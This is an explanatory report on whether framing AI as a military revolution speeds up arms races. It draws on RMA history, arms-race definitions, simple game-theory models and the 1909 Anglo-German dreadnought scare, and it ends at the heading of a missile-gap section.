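# Does calling AI a military revolution speed up arms races?

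## What do "military revolution" and "arms race" mean?

A revolution in military affairs, or RMA, is a change in war so large that older ways of fighting become obsolete. New technology usually sets it off, but the change also depends on new methods and forms of organisation. In the early 1990s, American defence planners took the idea from Soviet military writing. Officials, companies and analysts now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), often adding that whoever leads in AI will dominate. In an arms race, rivals build up arms in response to each other, faster than their normal rate. People tend to use the two phrases together because coming second looks intolerable if one technology will decide the next war.

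In this report, revolution framing means describing a technology as a break with the past that will decide future wars, whether or not the description is true. The question is whether this framing makes states and firms race, apart from anything the technology can do. This is hard to answer because a new weapon, a display of it in battle, an existing rivalry and talk of revolution often appear within a few years of each other. A build-up that follows the talk could be a response to any of them.

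### From Moscow to the Pentagon

Soviet officers had the idea first. Adamsky (2010), in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, describes how their theorists counted two earlier revolutions in twentieth-century war, the mechanisation of ground and air forces and the arrival of nuclear weapons and missiles. In the mid-1970s they declared a third, in which microelectronics, sensors and precision-guided munitions would let an army find and hit targets far behind the front, accurately enough for conventional weapons to do jobs that planners had reserved for tactical nuclear weapons. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977, argued for this most forcefully, under the name "military-technical revolution". The theory centred on the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network linking sensors, long-range weapons and command posts so that an army could destroy a target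 soon after spotting it.

Much of the hardware was American. Soviet writers credited the reconnaissance-strike complex to the United States, and their military dictionary listed it as a foreign term, while American specialists thought it was a purely Soviet idea. According to the American sources Adamsky cites, Soviet analysts who studied the tests of Assault Breaker, a 1970s project for hitting tanks far behind enemy lines, gave the US military far more credit than it deserved. So Moscow was alarmed at least partly by its own theory of what the Americans were doing.

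The alarm did not lead the Soviet Union to build the forces the General Staff wanted. The General Staff argued for a bigger military budget and for the kinds of weapons the West was buying, but the political leadership would not pay. Ogarkov fell out with the defence minister and lost his post in September 1984. The economy could not have produced the new weapons in large numbers anyway. Talk of a military revolution clearly helped the General Staff make its case, but a poor state with an unpopular advocate could still reject it.

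The most important reader of the Soviet writing in Washington was Andrew Marshall, who directed the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compares American military strength with that of rivals. In his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), the published edition of a 1992 Pentagon study, Marshall recalled that his office had picked up the Soviet writing in the mid-to-late 1970s. The Soviets seemed very worried, so his office concluded that it would be useful to "intensify those concerns" by investing further in the systems that worried them. Soviet talk of revolution thus influenced American thinking about what to buy, though the Americans wanted to exploit the Soviets' fear rather than share it. Marshall was writing more than two decades later and did not say how much money followed, if any.

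In 1991 Marshall assigned Andrew Krepinevich, then an army lieutenant colonel, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by CSBA, the Washington think tank that Krepinevich later directed, gives the hypothesis as follows: precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would fundamentally change war. In July 1992 Krepinevich tentatively concluded that they would. He thought the change was in its early stages, might take several decades and could raise military capabilities tenfold or more.

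The Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, had by then persuaded many people. Krepinevich more cautiously called the war a "glimpse" and compared it to Cambrai, a First World War battle remembered for its tanks. American forces had needed nearly six months to connect their systems and had still realised only a fraction of the potential.

The declassified original of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992) includes Marshall's covering memo to the Secretary of Defense. Marshall wrote that the Gulf War had played a major role in creating the consensus that a revolution was under way. He also wrote that the country had "no major enemy and a prospect of low defense budgets". In his view, the most capable potential competitors were allies, the Russians could not compete effectively for a decade or more, and the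 priority for the next couple of years was to shrink the forces without wrecking them. Whatever effect the idea had later, it entered American policy when the country had no rival to race against and no build-up in prospect.

Marshall's office later replaced "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), mainly because some readers thought the older term was almost entirely about technology. The new name did not end the confusion. Daniels (2022) writes in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* that after the Gulf War, people outside Marshall's office began to treat precision strike as "the" RMA, although Marshall had meant it as one RMA in a historical series. In his foreword to Gray's *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare* (2006), Douglas Lovelace called RMA the "most widely used, and abused, acronym" in American defence circles in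 the 1990s.

Some of the people using the word had doubts about it. *Signs of a Revolution*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called "revolution" an awkward word for a trend that could take fifty years or more. But it agreed that the change went beyond routine progress, noting that coalition aircraft had hit 150 separate targets on the first day of the Gulf War. Marshall himself still called the RMA "a hypothesis or conjecture" in a May 1994 memo, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011).

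### What makes a change revolutionary

Marshall's main point was that technology alone does not produce a military revolution. In a memo that Daniels quotes, he wrote that technology makes a revolution possible, but that the revolution happens "only when new concepts of operation develop" and, in many cases, new military organisations too. Krepinevich included the same point in his 1992 definition, which has four components. Daniels uses them to judge AI and explains them as follows.

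Technological change is an advance such as better engines or better pattern recognition. Military systems evolution means building that advance into military equipment. Operational innovation is finding new ways to fight with the equipment, and organisational adaptation is restructuring the force to suit. In the German blitzkrieg of the Second World War, the operational innovation was to base attacks on speed and massed tanks, and the organisational adaptation was to separate the tank units from soldiers who moved on foot. By this standard, a military can have impressive technology for years without having had a revolution, which is roughly what Daniels concluded about AI in 2022.

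Even the textbook cases are disputed. Daniels argues that the American navy's way of organising aircraft carriers gave it a decisive advantage over Japan's navy, which had equally modern ships and planes. Krepinevich concluded nearly the opposite, that both navies saw what carriers could do and acted on it, so neither gained the dominance that Germany had on land from 1939 to 1942.

The number of revolutions also varies by author. Krepinevich counted about four since the Napoleonic Wars in his 1992 study, then as many as ten since the fourteenth century in his National Interest article, *Cavalry to Computer*. The historians Williamson Murray and MacGregor Knox, whom Gray discusses, count only five "military revolutions", which they define as upheavals that remake politics and society as well as armies. They use RMA for the smaller changes that states pursue deliberately. The military historian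 Christopher Lawrence, who put Marshall's August 1993 memo online in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions* (2025), says he has always believed in an *evolution* in military affairs.

Gray deals with the disagreement by defining an RMA very briefly, as a radical change in the character or conduct of war. Hundley's definition, in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (1999), a study for the research organisation RAND, is easier to check. He says an RMA makes a core skill of a dominant military obsolete, creates a new core skill in some new dimension of warfare, or does both. He also found that there are probably as many failed RMAs as successful ones, and that a new method's value is often in doubt until battle proves it.

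Anyone who calls a technology revolutionary before a war has tested it is making a forecast. Governments have to budget on such forecasts even though, by Hundley's count, the forecasts are not especially likely to be right.

### What counts as an arms race

"Arms race" is also used loosely, for nearly any competition involving weapons. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites a narrower definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. He defined an arms race as simultaneous, abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by competition between them and not by domestic factors. Wallace applied the term only to states of roughly comparable capability whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.

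He also gave figures for "abnormal". Military spending historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25. At 5 percent a budget doubles in about fourteen years, at 10 percent in about seven, and at 25 percent in a little over three.

Other scholars set different thresholds or none at all, and the choice can change the results. Wallace studied whether arms races lead to war, and by his measure 23 of the 28 disputes that followed a race ended in war. Paul Diehl could not reproduce that measure, which might also have counted cases where only one state was arming. In his own 1983 count, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed a race ended in war.

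Several kinds of competition fall outside the definition. A state that replaces old equipment with new is modernising, even if it has a particular rival in mind, so long as its spending grows at the usual pace. A contest to adopt a general-purpose technology is not an arms race either. Scharre compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and points out how much early adoption can matter: between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia, slow to industrialise, managed 7 percent. Those gains eventually turned into military power, but the countries were racing to industrialise. Companies competing to sell the best AI model are also not in an arms race, even if they spend at a rate far above any of Wallace's thresholds, because most of the money does not go into weapons.

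Scharre sees something closer to a security dilemma in military AI. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard definition in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes when the rival reacts and both end up no safer, or worse off. He also argued that competing can be rational even when the other side will arm in response.

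Beliefs about the other side can drive a security dilemma, even without abnormal spending and even if nobody involved wants a race. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany turned to chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on gas, and the result was more suffering on both sides with no significant advantage to either.

### Four tests

Revolution framing caused a build-up if the build-up would have been smaller, later or absent without it. We can't test this directly, but four questions help narrow down the answer.

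1. Did the build-up start after the words? Precision-guided bombs were in use in Vietnam and Assault Breaker dates from the 1970s, so the Pentagon's RMA talk of the 1990s cannot have caused either. It also matters who could have heard the words. Krepinevich wrote in 1992 that the Gulf War had already led many states to start developing countermeasures. The Pentagon did not release his study until 1997, and Gray dates the public debate to 1993 at the latest, so those states were probably reacting to the war.

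2. Do internal documents cite the words? Speeches are weak evidence, because officials reach for grand language to sell what they already wanted. A memo or a set of minutes from before the decision, giving the coming revolution as a reason for it, is much stronger. The archive is usually patchy, and silence in it proves little.

3. Did spending rise, or only move between programmes? In his 1994 memo Marshall said he would cut the size of the force further, if he had to, to free resources for exploring the RMA. A government that follows such advice has changed what it buys without arming any faster. The total can also hide things: a flat budget is compatible with a sharp race in one class of weapon, so both figures are worth having.

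4. Would the rivalry or the weapon alone explain it? Krepinevich observed that a technology's military payoff is sometimes so clear that competition quickly develops among all who feel the need and have the means. He gave nuclear weapons as an example and, less confidently, HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906. Where that holds, the words may add nothing.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer and the one that most often decides a case. It helps to compare the state with one that heard the same talk but had no enemy, or one that faced the same weapon before anybody called it revolutionary. Without such a comparison, one can usually say only that the framing may have affected the size or timing of a build-up that was coming anyway.

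## How could calling a technology revolutionary make states race, or hold back?

If calling a weapon revolutionary makes a state arm faster, it does so by changing what its leaders believe. Three beliefs matter most: how much the state would gain by arming while its rival does not, how much it would lose if only the rival armed, and how likely the rival is to arm.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, built his account of arms races around these beliefs. He borrowed Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but one who expects another to leave for a rabbit does better to leave too than to go hungry. In Jervis's version, the stag is mutual disarmament and the rabbit is a private stock of arms, so two states can both prefer disarmament and still end up armed. He contrasted this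 with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, at least if they play only once. He also argued that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are.

How vulnerable states feel depends a good deal on whether they think attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis defines attack as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other army and take its land than to protect one's own. The important figure for arms races is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on attack. If it takes fifty cents, a $100 build-up by one side requires a $50 response from the other, then a $25 response from the first, and the race dies down. If it takes more than a dollar, each response has to be larger than the last.

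*The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that leaders can badly misjudge whether weapons favour attack or defence. By 1914 machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, yet generals and politicians across Europe expected attackers to win quickly. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that better firearms helped the attacker. He reasoned that if two thousand men attack one thousand and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire ten thousand more. The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders shoot from cover.

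Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, concluded that states that think attack is strong will act as if it were, and will arm harder and faster. After three historical case studies, he judged that the perceived balance between offense and defense mattered even more than the real one.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, disputes the 1914 example. Drawing on newer histories, he argues that German leaders did not misjudge modern war or enter it with a bold plan for quick victory. Van Evera relied heavily on quotations from speeches, popular books and memoirs, but generals can boast in public while worrying in private. Van Evera himself noted that some German planners recognised the defender's advantage on the battlefield. If Lieber is right, the best-known example of a mistaken military belief driving policy does not hold for Germany, its most important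 country.

### Four routes to racing

Calling a technology revolutionary could make states race most directly by making leaders think they have more to win or lose. A leader who believes that one technology will decide the next war has reason to expect more gain from having it alone and more loss from facing a rival who has it. Jervis thought that fear of the loss did most to drive the security dilemma, and one of his examples is the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters answered that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, and anyone who calls a weapon decisive is claiming that it would be very dangerous.

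Talk of a contest can also make people overlook the peaceful outcome. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for a British defence committee, considered whether to extend a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He compared three possibilities: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

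Calling a technology revolutionary could also make states race by leading planners to overestimate their rivals. Van Evera argues that governments guard military secrets more tightly when they think attack is strong, so each side has to estimate what the other has. Planners estimate high, because underspending looks "disastrous whereas overspending is merely wasteful". The more decisive they think a technology is, the more dangerous underspending looks, and the less evidence they need before they assume the worst. Jervis similarly argued that a state that expects the next war to be over in weeks cannot wait for unambiguous proof that the other side is arming. The Soviet analysts who overestimated what American engineers had achieved with Assault Breaker may have reasoned this way.

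A third route is through money, because "we must not miss the revolution" is a good argument for armed services that want budgets and arms makers that want orders. The argument invites threat inflation, or presenting a danger as larger or nearer than the evidence supports. Van Evera thinks militaries are prone to this anyway, and that it does most harm when they alone hold the information, because nobody outside can correct them. He drew on Jack Snyder's study of French, German and Russian war planning, which traced the armies' preference for attack before 1914 largely to their own interests as organisations.

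Germany is Van Evera's main example. Its military exaggerated both the danger to the country and the benefits of empire for self-serving reasons, and some officials knew it. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran the Foreign Office, admitted in 1910 that if Germany did not conjure up a war, nobody else would. But much of the public believed the exaggerations, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared that extreme nationalists would eventually make any reasonable policy impossible. A military service that inflates a threat to win funding may also limit what its government can do later.

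The last way this language could make states race is by frightening a rival. A minister who tells parliament that the country must lead in a decisive technology also tells the rival to expect a bid for superiority. Leaders often overlook this because they know they mean no harm. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, Soviet alarm would be proof of Soviet guilt. Jervis thought this mistake was common and made spirals worse, because each side took the other's fear as a sign of hostility. He noted that in the stag hunt, too, a hunter who merely says he suspects someone will run off makes the others more likely to run.

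### Three routes to restraint

The same talk can also make states more careful. If leaders on both sides believe that a weapon endangers its owner too, each has a reason to hold back even when it could get ahead. According to Jervis, both superpowers came to see the danger of relying on bombers and missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground, since each side would be tempted to fire first. This was one reason they replaced those weapons.

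But he added that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood their position at the time, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Fear of a weapon seems to help only when the frightened state has a safer option than using it or building more.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), a paper he first presented in 1995, that states should be more cautious when conquest is easy, because a war can end in total defeat. Van Evera accepted the logic but found very few policymakers in history who had reasoned this way. Easier attack is also not always worse for states in the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, where two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, but they do worse in the middle of the range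 than when attack is easiest.

A state can look for a cheap way to defeat a new weapon instead of copying it. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that infantry missiles costing about $20,000 could destroy a high proportion of the tanks they were fired at, which cost around half a million dollars each. A country could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank, so one that wanted only to defend itself could stay out of a tank race. When the United States announced a missile shield in the 1980s, the Soviet Union preferred countermeasures to imitation. Talk of revolution may still raise spending in such cases, but by less and on different things.

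States can also wait. If a technology will soon make today's weapons obsolete, buying them now is a waste, and a government that believes in the coming revolution may cut its purchases. Andrew Marshall's 1994 advice to shrink the force, if necessary, to pay for exploring the RMA came close to this. Whether a state can safely wait depends on its position. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars: Britain, an island, could wait for an aggressor to show itself before reacting, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would by then have been in grave danger. Waiting also creates what Van Evera calls a window, a period when a rival may be tempted to act because its advantage is temporary. And a state that postpones purchases often spends more on research meanwhile, which the rival may not see as restraint.

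### Two states, four cases

A small model makes it easier to see when each route matters. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not measure anything. (Published models of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, have similar ingredients.)

Two states each choose to race or hold back. Each starts with a payoff of 5, and racing lowers its payoff by 1. A is the gain a state expects if only it races, and L is the loss it expects if only its rival races. D is the danger that each racer adds for both states, for example through accidents or hasty deployment. All three represent leaders' beliefs, so talk can change them. State 1's payoffs are as follows, and State 2's mirror them.

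| State 1's payoff | State 2 holds | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds | 5 | 5 − L − D |
| State 1 races | 4 + A − D | 4 − 2D |

Racing is better than holding back against a rival that holds back if 4 + A − D is more than 5, which means that A exceeds 1 + D. It is better against a rival that races if 4 − 2D is more than 5 − L − D, which means that L exceeds 1 + D. The tables below list State 1's payoff first.

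Start with a modest technology, where A and L are both 0.5 and D is 0.

| | State 2 holds | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds | 5, 5 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| State 1 races | 4.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

Racing costs each state more than it could win or lose in the race, so both hold back, whatever they expect the other to do.

Now suppose that speeches and reports persuade both governments that the same technology is winner-takes-all. A and L rise to 3, and D stays at 0.

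| | State 2 holds | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| State 1 races | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, each state gets 7 rather than 5 if the other holds back, and 4 rather than 2 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 4 each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back. If the speeches were wrong and the true values were still 0.5, each has lost 1 for nothing, and they may not discover the mistake without a war.

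In the third case, the prize is as large as before, but both governments also believe racing is very dangerous for everyone, so D is 3.

| | State 2 holds | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds | 5, 5 | −1, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, −1 | −2, −2 |

Both states hold back again. Even a state that has fallen behind would rather stay behind (−1) than race and add to the danger (−2). This is the strongest argument for warning people about a weapon, but the warning has to frighten states a lot. With A and L at 3, neither state stops racing unless D is above 2. If a moderate warning raises D only to 1, both still race and each gets 2, which is worse than the 4 they got when they thought racing was safe.

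Both sides also have to believe the warning. If State 1 thinks D is 3 and State 2 thinks it is 0, State 1 holds back while State 2 races and takes the lead. People who want to slow a race by describing its dangers therefore need to persuade both governments, and they do not always say how they would do so.

In the last case, the gain from racing alone is modest (A = 1), the loss from falling behind is large (L = 3), and racing adds some danger (D = 1).

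| | State 2 holds | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here neither state wants to start a race. Each gets 5 if both hold back and 4 if it races alone. But if the other races, each does better by racing too, getting 2 instead of 1. This is Jervis's stag hunt, and each state does what it expects the other to do.

### How announcing a race can start one

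In that last case, a state does better by racing if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above one half. Suppose each government puts the chance at 30 percent. Holding back is then worth 3.8 on average and racing 3.4, so both hold back. Then a senior official on one side announces that the two countries are in a race, and both governments raise their estimate to 60 percent. Holding back is now worth 2.6 and racing 2.8, so both race and each gets 2, although the announcement did not change the weapon, the prize or the danger.

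Framing can have the same effect without changing a government's estimate of its rival. If talk of a decisive weapon raises L from 3 to 5, the tipping point falls from one half to one quarter, and a government that still puts the chance at 30 percent will now race.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a little fear can be enough to start an arms race. Its two governments face the same incentives as the states in the model above, except that each knows only its own cost of arming and there is a small chance that the other is a type that always arms. In a made-up example, the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.5, falling behind costs 3, and arming alone gains 0.1. Governments whose cost is below 0.1, which are 4 percent of those possible, will arm regardless. A government with a slightly higher cost would hold back if it were sure its rival would,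 but a 4 percent chance that the rival arms is enough to make it arm too. That raises the share to about 9 percent, which leads governments with still higher costs to arm. The share rises to 14 percent, then 20, and by the eleventh round it includes everyone. Both governments are then certain to arm, even though in about 92 percent of pairs both would have held back if they could have trusted each other.

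Fear spreads this far if, for every possible cost of arming, the share of governments at or below that cost, multiplied by the loss from falling behind, is at least as large as the cost. It stops earlier when too few governments have a low cost of arming. A larger perceived loss makes the condition easier to meet, so calling a weapon decisive could make fear spread this far when it would otherwise have stopped early.

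Baliga and Sjöström also found that talk can prevent an arms race. In their model, each government sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message before deciding whether to arm. Governments that strongly want to avoid arming send the conciliatory message. So do the few that will arm in any case, because they want the rival unarmed. The governments in between send the aggressive message, since they care most about knowing what the other will do. Because this middle group doesn't send the conciliatory message, the chain stops, and most pairs exchange friendly messages and don't arm. If committed aggressors are rare, the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost zero. Occasionally, a peaceful government trusts one that arms anyway. Baliga and Sjöström's example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to keep it. Such talk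 achieves nothing in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side is known to prefer arming.

Outsiders can also provoke aggression. Baliga and Sjöström's later paper *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* models a third party who wants one country to be aggressive and can only make public statements. Those statements make both governments more likely to choose the aggressive action, because each expects the other to react. The model assumes that the third party knows exactly what the home government's leader wants, a strong assumption for an arms maker or a newspaper columnist. The result also holds only when falling behind would hurt more than getting ahead would help, as in the stag hunt.

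When the prize is large and falling behind hurts little, announcing a race can make a rival hold back. Suppose A is 3 and L and D are both 1. If both states race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets 3. Each state would most like to race alone, but if its rival races, it would rather hold back. So if one convinces the other that it will race no matter what, the other's best reply is to hold back. Jervis calls this game Chicken, and officials who say they will win an arms race may hope they are playing it. But if the rival fears falling behind as much as in the stag hunt, the same announcement leads it to race too.

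### Do states listen to talk at all?

Realists, who explain state behavior mainly by relative power and the absence of any authority above states, have good reason to doubt much of this. Every government, peaceful or aggressive, prefers its rival unarmed and will say whatever helps bring that about, so its statements are weak evidence of its intentions. Even a sincere promise gives little assurance because, as Jervis himself says, leaders cannot bind their successors. A careful planner therefore watches the other side's capabilities and ignores its statements.

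On this view, speeches accompany arms races that states already had reason to run. Realists can use the test in Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), which is whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself, given its situation. If it is, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. If the build-up fits the situation badly, it leaves the state less secure and makes war unnecessarily likely. In the winner-takes-all case above, racing is sensible if A and L really are 3 and a mistake if they are really 0.5.

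Planners have to estimate A and L, but they cannot measure the effect of a weapon that no army has used in battle. Even battle may not settle the question. Five years after the 1973 war, Jervis reported that further study had cast doubt on the early enthusiasm for anti-tank missiles, and he declined to say whether attack or defence now had the advantage. When experts are this unsure, a confident statement from a government that owns the weapon is evidence about what the weapon can do, so even a state that attends only to capabilities may have to take such statements into account.

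Jervis thought this had happened with nuclear weapons. In his view, allies and neutrals, and to a lesser extent the Soviet Union, had taken their ideas about whether extra missiles brought political advantage largely from the American debate. He doubted that third countries would have judged the superpowers by the size of their stockpiles if most American spokesmen had called anything beyond a secure ability to retaliate a waste of money. This is a guess about something that didn't happen, but a reasonable one.

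A government may have reason to race even if it doubts that a technology is revolutionary. Suppose it cannot tell whether the technology is modest, as in the first case (A and L at 0.5), or winner-takes-all, as in the second (both at 3). Whatever its rival does, racing leaves it 0.5 worse off than holding if the technology is modest, but 2 better off if the technology is decisive. It should race if it thinks the revolutionary claim has more than a one-in-five chance of being true. Hundley found about as many failed revolutions as successful ones, so even a sceptical government might well put the chance above one in five.

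The reply to the realists works only for unproven weapons. Once a weapon has shown what it can do, talk is much less likely to change anyone's estimate of it. Even before then, planners have test results, budgets and their own engineers, and a realist can fairly answer that these shape estimates more than speeches do. The model cannot settle that disagreement because it takes beliefs about the weapon as given.

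How much harm a wrong guess does depends on the rival. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states, which want more than they have, from insecure ones, which arm because they are afraid. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state, partly by building up military advantages and showing resolve. Doing the same to an insecure state can create a security dilemma. The opposite mistake can also do harm. Jervis writes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and that their policy helped to destroy Europe.

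## What happened after battleships, missiles and missile shields were called revolutionary?

No navy had fought a fleet battle with dreadnoughts in 1909, nobody had fired an intercontinental missile at an enemy in 1957, and nobody had a working space laser in 1983, so what people said about these weapons could make a difference. Officials made forecasts about all three, and archives now show how accurate those forecasts were and who acted on them.

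### The dreadnought and the scare of 1909

Britain launched the battleship HMS Dreadnought in February 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four heavy guns, and it was faster than any of them. The Churchill Archives Centre describes it as a revolutionary ship that effectively made every other battleship obsolete, and many people thought so at the time. This belief was awkward for Britain, which owned more of the older battleships than any other country. If those ships no longer counted, Britain led Germany by only a few new ships.

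Germany had set out to challenge the Royal Navy years earlier, with its navy bills of 1898 and 1900 (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, large enough to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. The 1906 bill put the new type of ship into the existing programme, at three large ships a year, and the 1908 bill raised the rate to four a year for four years.

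Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the British navy), told Parliament that Germany was already laying down two battleships and an armoured cruiser a year in 1905 (Hansard, 1909). So at first Dreadnought made the German ships bigger and more expensive without adding to their number. Tirpitz needed about 35 percent more money in 1906 to keep building three a year.

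Britain, which had started the supposed revolution, built less after it. The Liberals, who took office in December 1905, cut the previous government's plan for four large armoured ships a year, hoping to persuade other countries to slow down too. McKenna reported the results in a July 1909 debate (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, 1909).

| Large armoured ships laid down | Britain | Germany |
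|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 3 | 1 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 5 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |

Germany started its fifth ship of 1908–09 early, taking it from the next year's programme, and early starts like this set off the 1909 naval scare. In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty learned that German shipyards had already been promised contracts for 1909 and were collecting material. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, British planners had assumed that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but they now expected 17 and thought 21 possible, against 18 British ones.

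McKenna told the House of Commons in March 1909 that Germany would finish thirteen dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of nine. *Grave Situation*, a United Press Association cable report, described the speech as shaking the resolve of most of the Labour Party and of the MPs' Reduction of Armaments Committee to vote against the increase. Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, went further, calculating that Germany could have thirteen dreadnoughts to Britain's ten by December 1910 (The Spectator, 1909). The opposition's slogan was "We want eight and we won't wait." Tirpitz replied in the German parliament that Germany would have only thirteen in the autumn of 1912, according to newspapers in the Papers Past archive.

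Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

Lloyd George, who opposed the spending as Chancellor of the Exchequer, dismissed the intelligence as "contractors' gossip", and some historians have suspected that the Admiralty exaggerated to get money. Seligmann concluded from the files that the admirals believed what they were saying. They gave the same numbers in private letters, where they had nobody to persuade, and the navy's confidential handbook still treated the early contracts as fact in 1913. McKenna had come from the Treasury as a known opponent of naval spending, and he risked his career on the bigger programme.

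Most of the raw information was also right. Tirpitz admitted in late March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early to get a better price, and said that one yard might have started work to keep its men. The Admiralty's mistake was to assume that ships begun early would be finished early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship, and a single combine made nearly all the armour and rarely delivered it on time. British officers who toured Germany had seen the excellent shipyards and Krupp's growing gun factories, but they knew little about the armour delays.

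They had also heard a harmless explanation, that the yards were starting early to keep men employed in a slump. Commander Philip Dumas, the naval attaché who left Berlin that summer, wrote that he had told the Admiralty this in August 1908. Ten days after their meeting, Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, gave McKenna almost the same reason in a letter. By the winter the Admiralty was assuming the worst, which Seligmann thinks was more likely out of prudence than suspicion of Germany. One Foreign Office official wrote that what mattered was "what they can do when the need arises", not what the Germans said they had done or meant to do.

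Arms makers helped raise the alarm about Germany's naval buildup. In 1906 H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, warned that Krupp was expanding, and a senior officer noted that he would like to hear it from "an unprejudiced source". The navy then relied heavily on Sir Trevor Dawson, who once walked out on the ice off a Danzig shipyard to check whether it had laid down a battleship early, which it had. Dawson was a former naval officer, which seems to be why the Admiralty trusted him. But he was also a senior manager at Vickers, which had as much to gain from a bigger navy as Mulliner's firm did.

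In the papers that Seligmann quotes, officials argued that Britain must build by pointing to shipyards, gun factories and purchases of nickel for armour, not by calling the dreadnought revolutionary. But the totals that frightened them left out every older battleship, so they had already accepted that it was revolutionary. That framing led them to measure Britain's safety in dreadnoughts alone, and the bad forecast then made Britain seem to be in danger.

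In July 1909 the government announced that it would build all eight ships. Winston Churchill, who had fought the increase in cabinet, later said that the Admiralty had demanded six and the economists had offered four. By then McKenna was telling the Commons that there was not "the faintest ground for alarm" in 1909. He based his case on what would happen if Germany went on building faster for ten or fifteen years, and on new Italian and Austrian programmes of four ships each. The navy estimates rose from about £32.3 million in 1908–09 to the £40.6 million that McKenna presented for 1910–11 (Hansard 1910). That is about 12 percent a year, which is above Wallace's threshold for an arms race, but the threshold applies to the total military spending of both countries and these figures cover only one country's navy.

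Until 1911, Germany kept to the four ships a year set by the 1908 bill rather than speeding up in reply. Bönker thinks Britain had won the race almost as soon as it started. By his count, Britain had forty-five dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction in 1914, and Germany had twenty-six.

Talk of a revolution in battleships cannot have caused the German build-up, which began eight years before Dreadnought. It also didn't make the Liberals race in 1906, when Britain had almost no competition in building the new ships. The rivalry with Germany would have led Britain to build more in 1909 anyway, and four ships were already in the estimates. But it is hard to see a cabinet that included Lloyd George and Churchill agreeing to four more if the Admiralty had correctly forecast ten German ships.

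Belief in the dreadnought also spread well beyond the North Sea. Brazil, Argentina and Chile ordered dreadnoughts from British and American yards, although none of them had any part in the Anglo-German quarrel. They were rivals of one another, so their orders can't be attributed to the new ship alone, but they probably would not have spent so much on battleships without it.

### The missile gap

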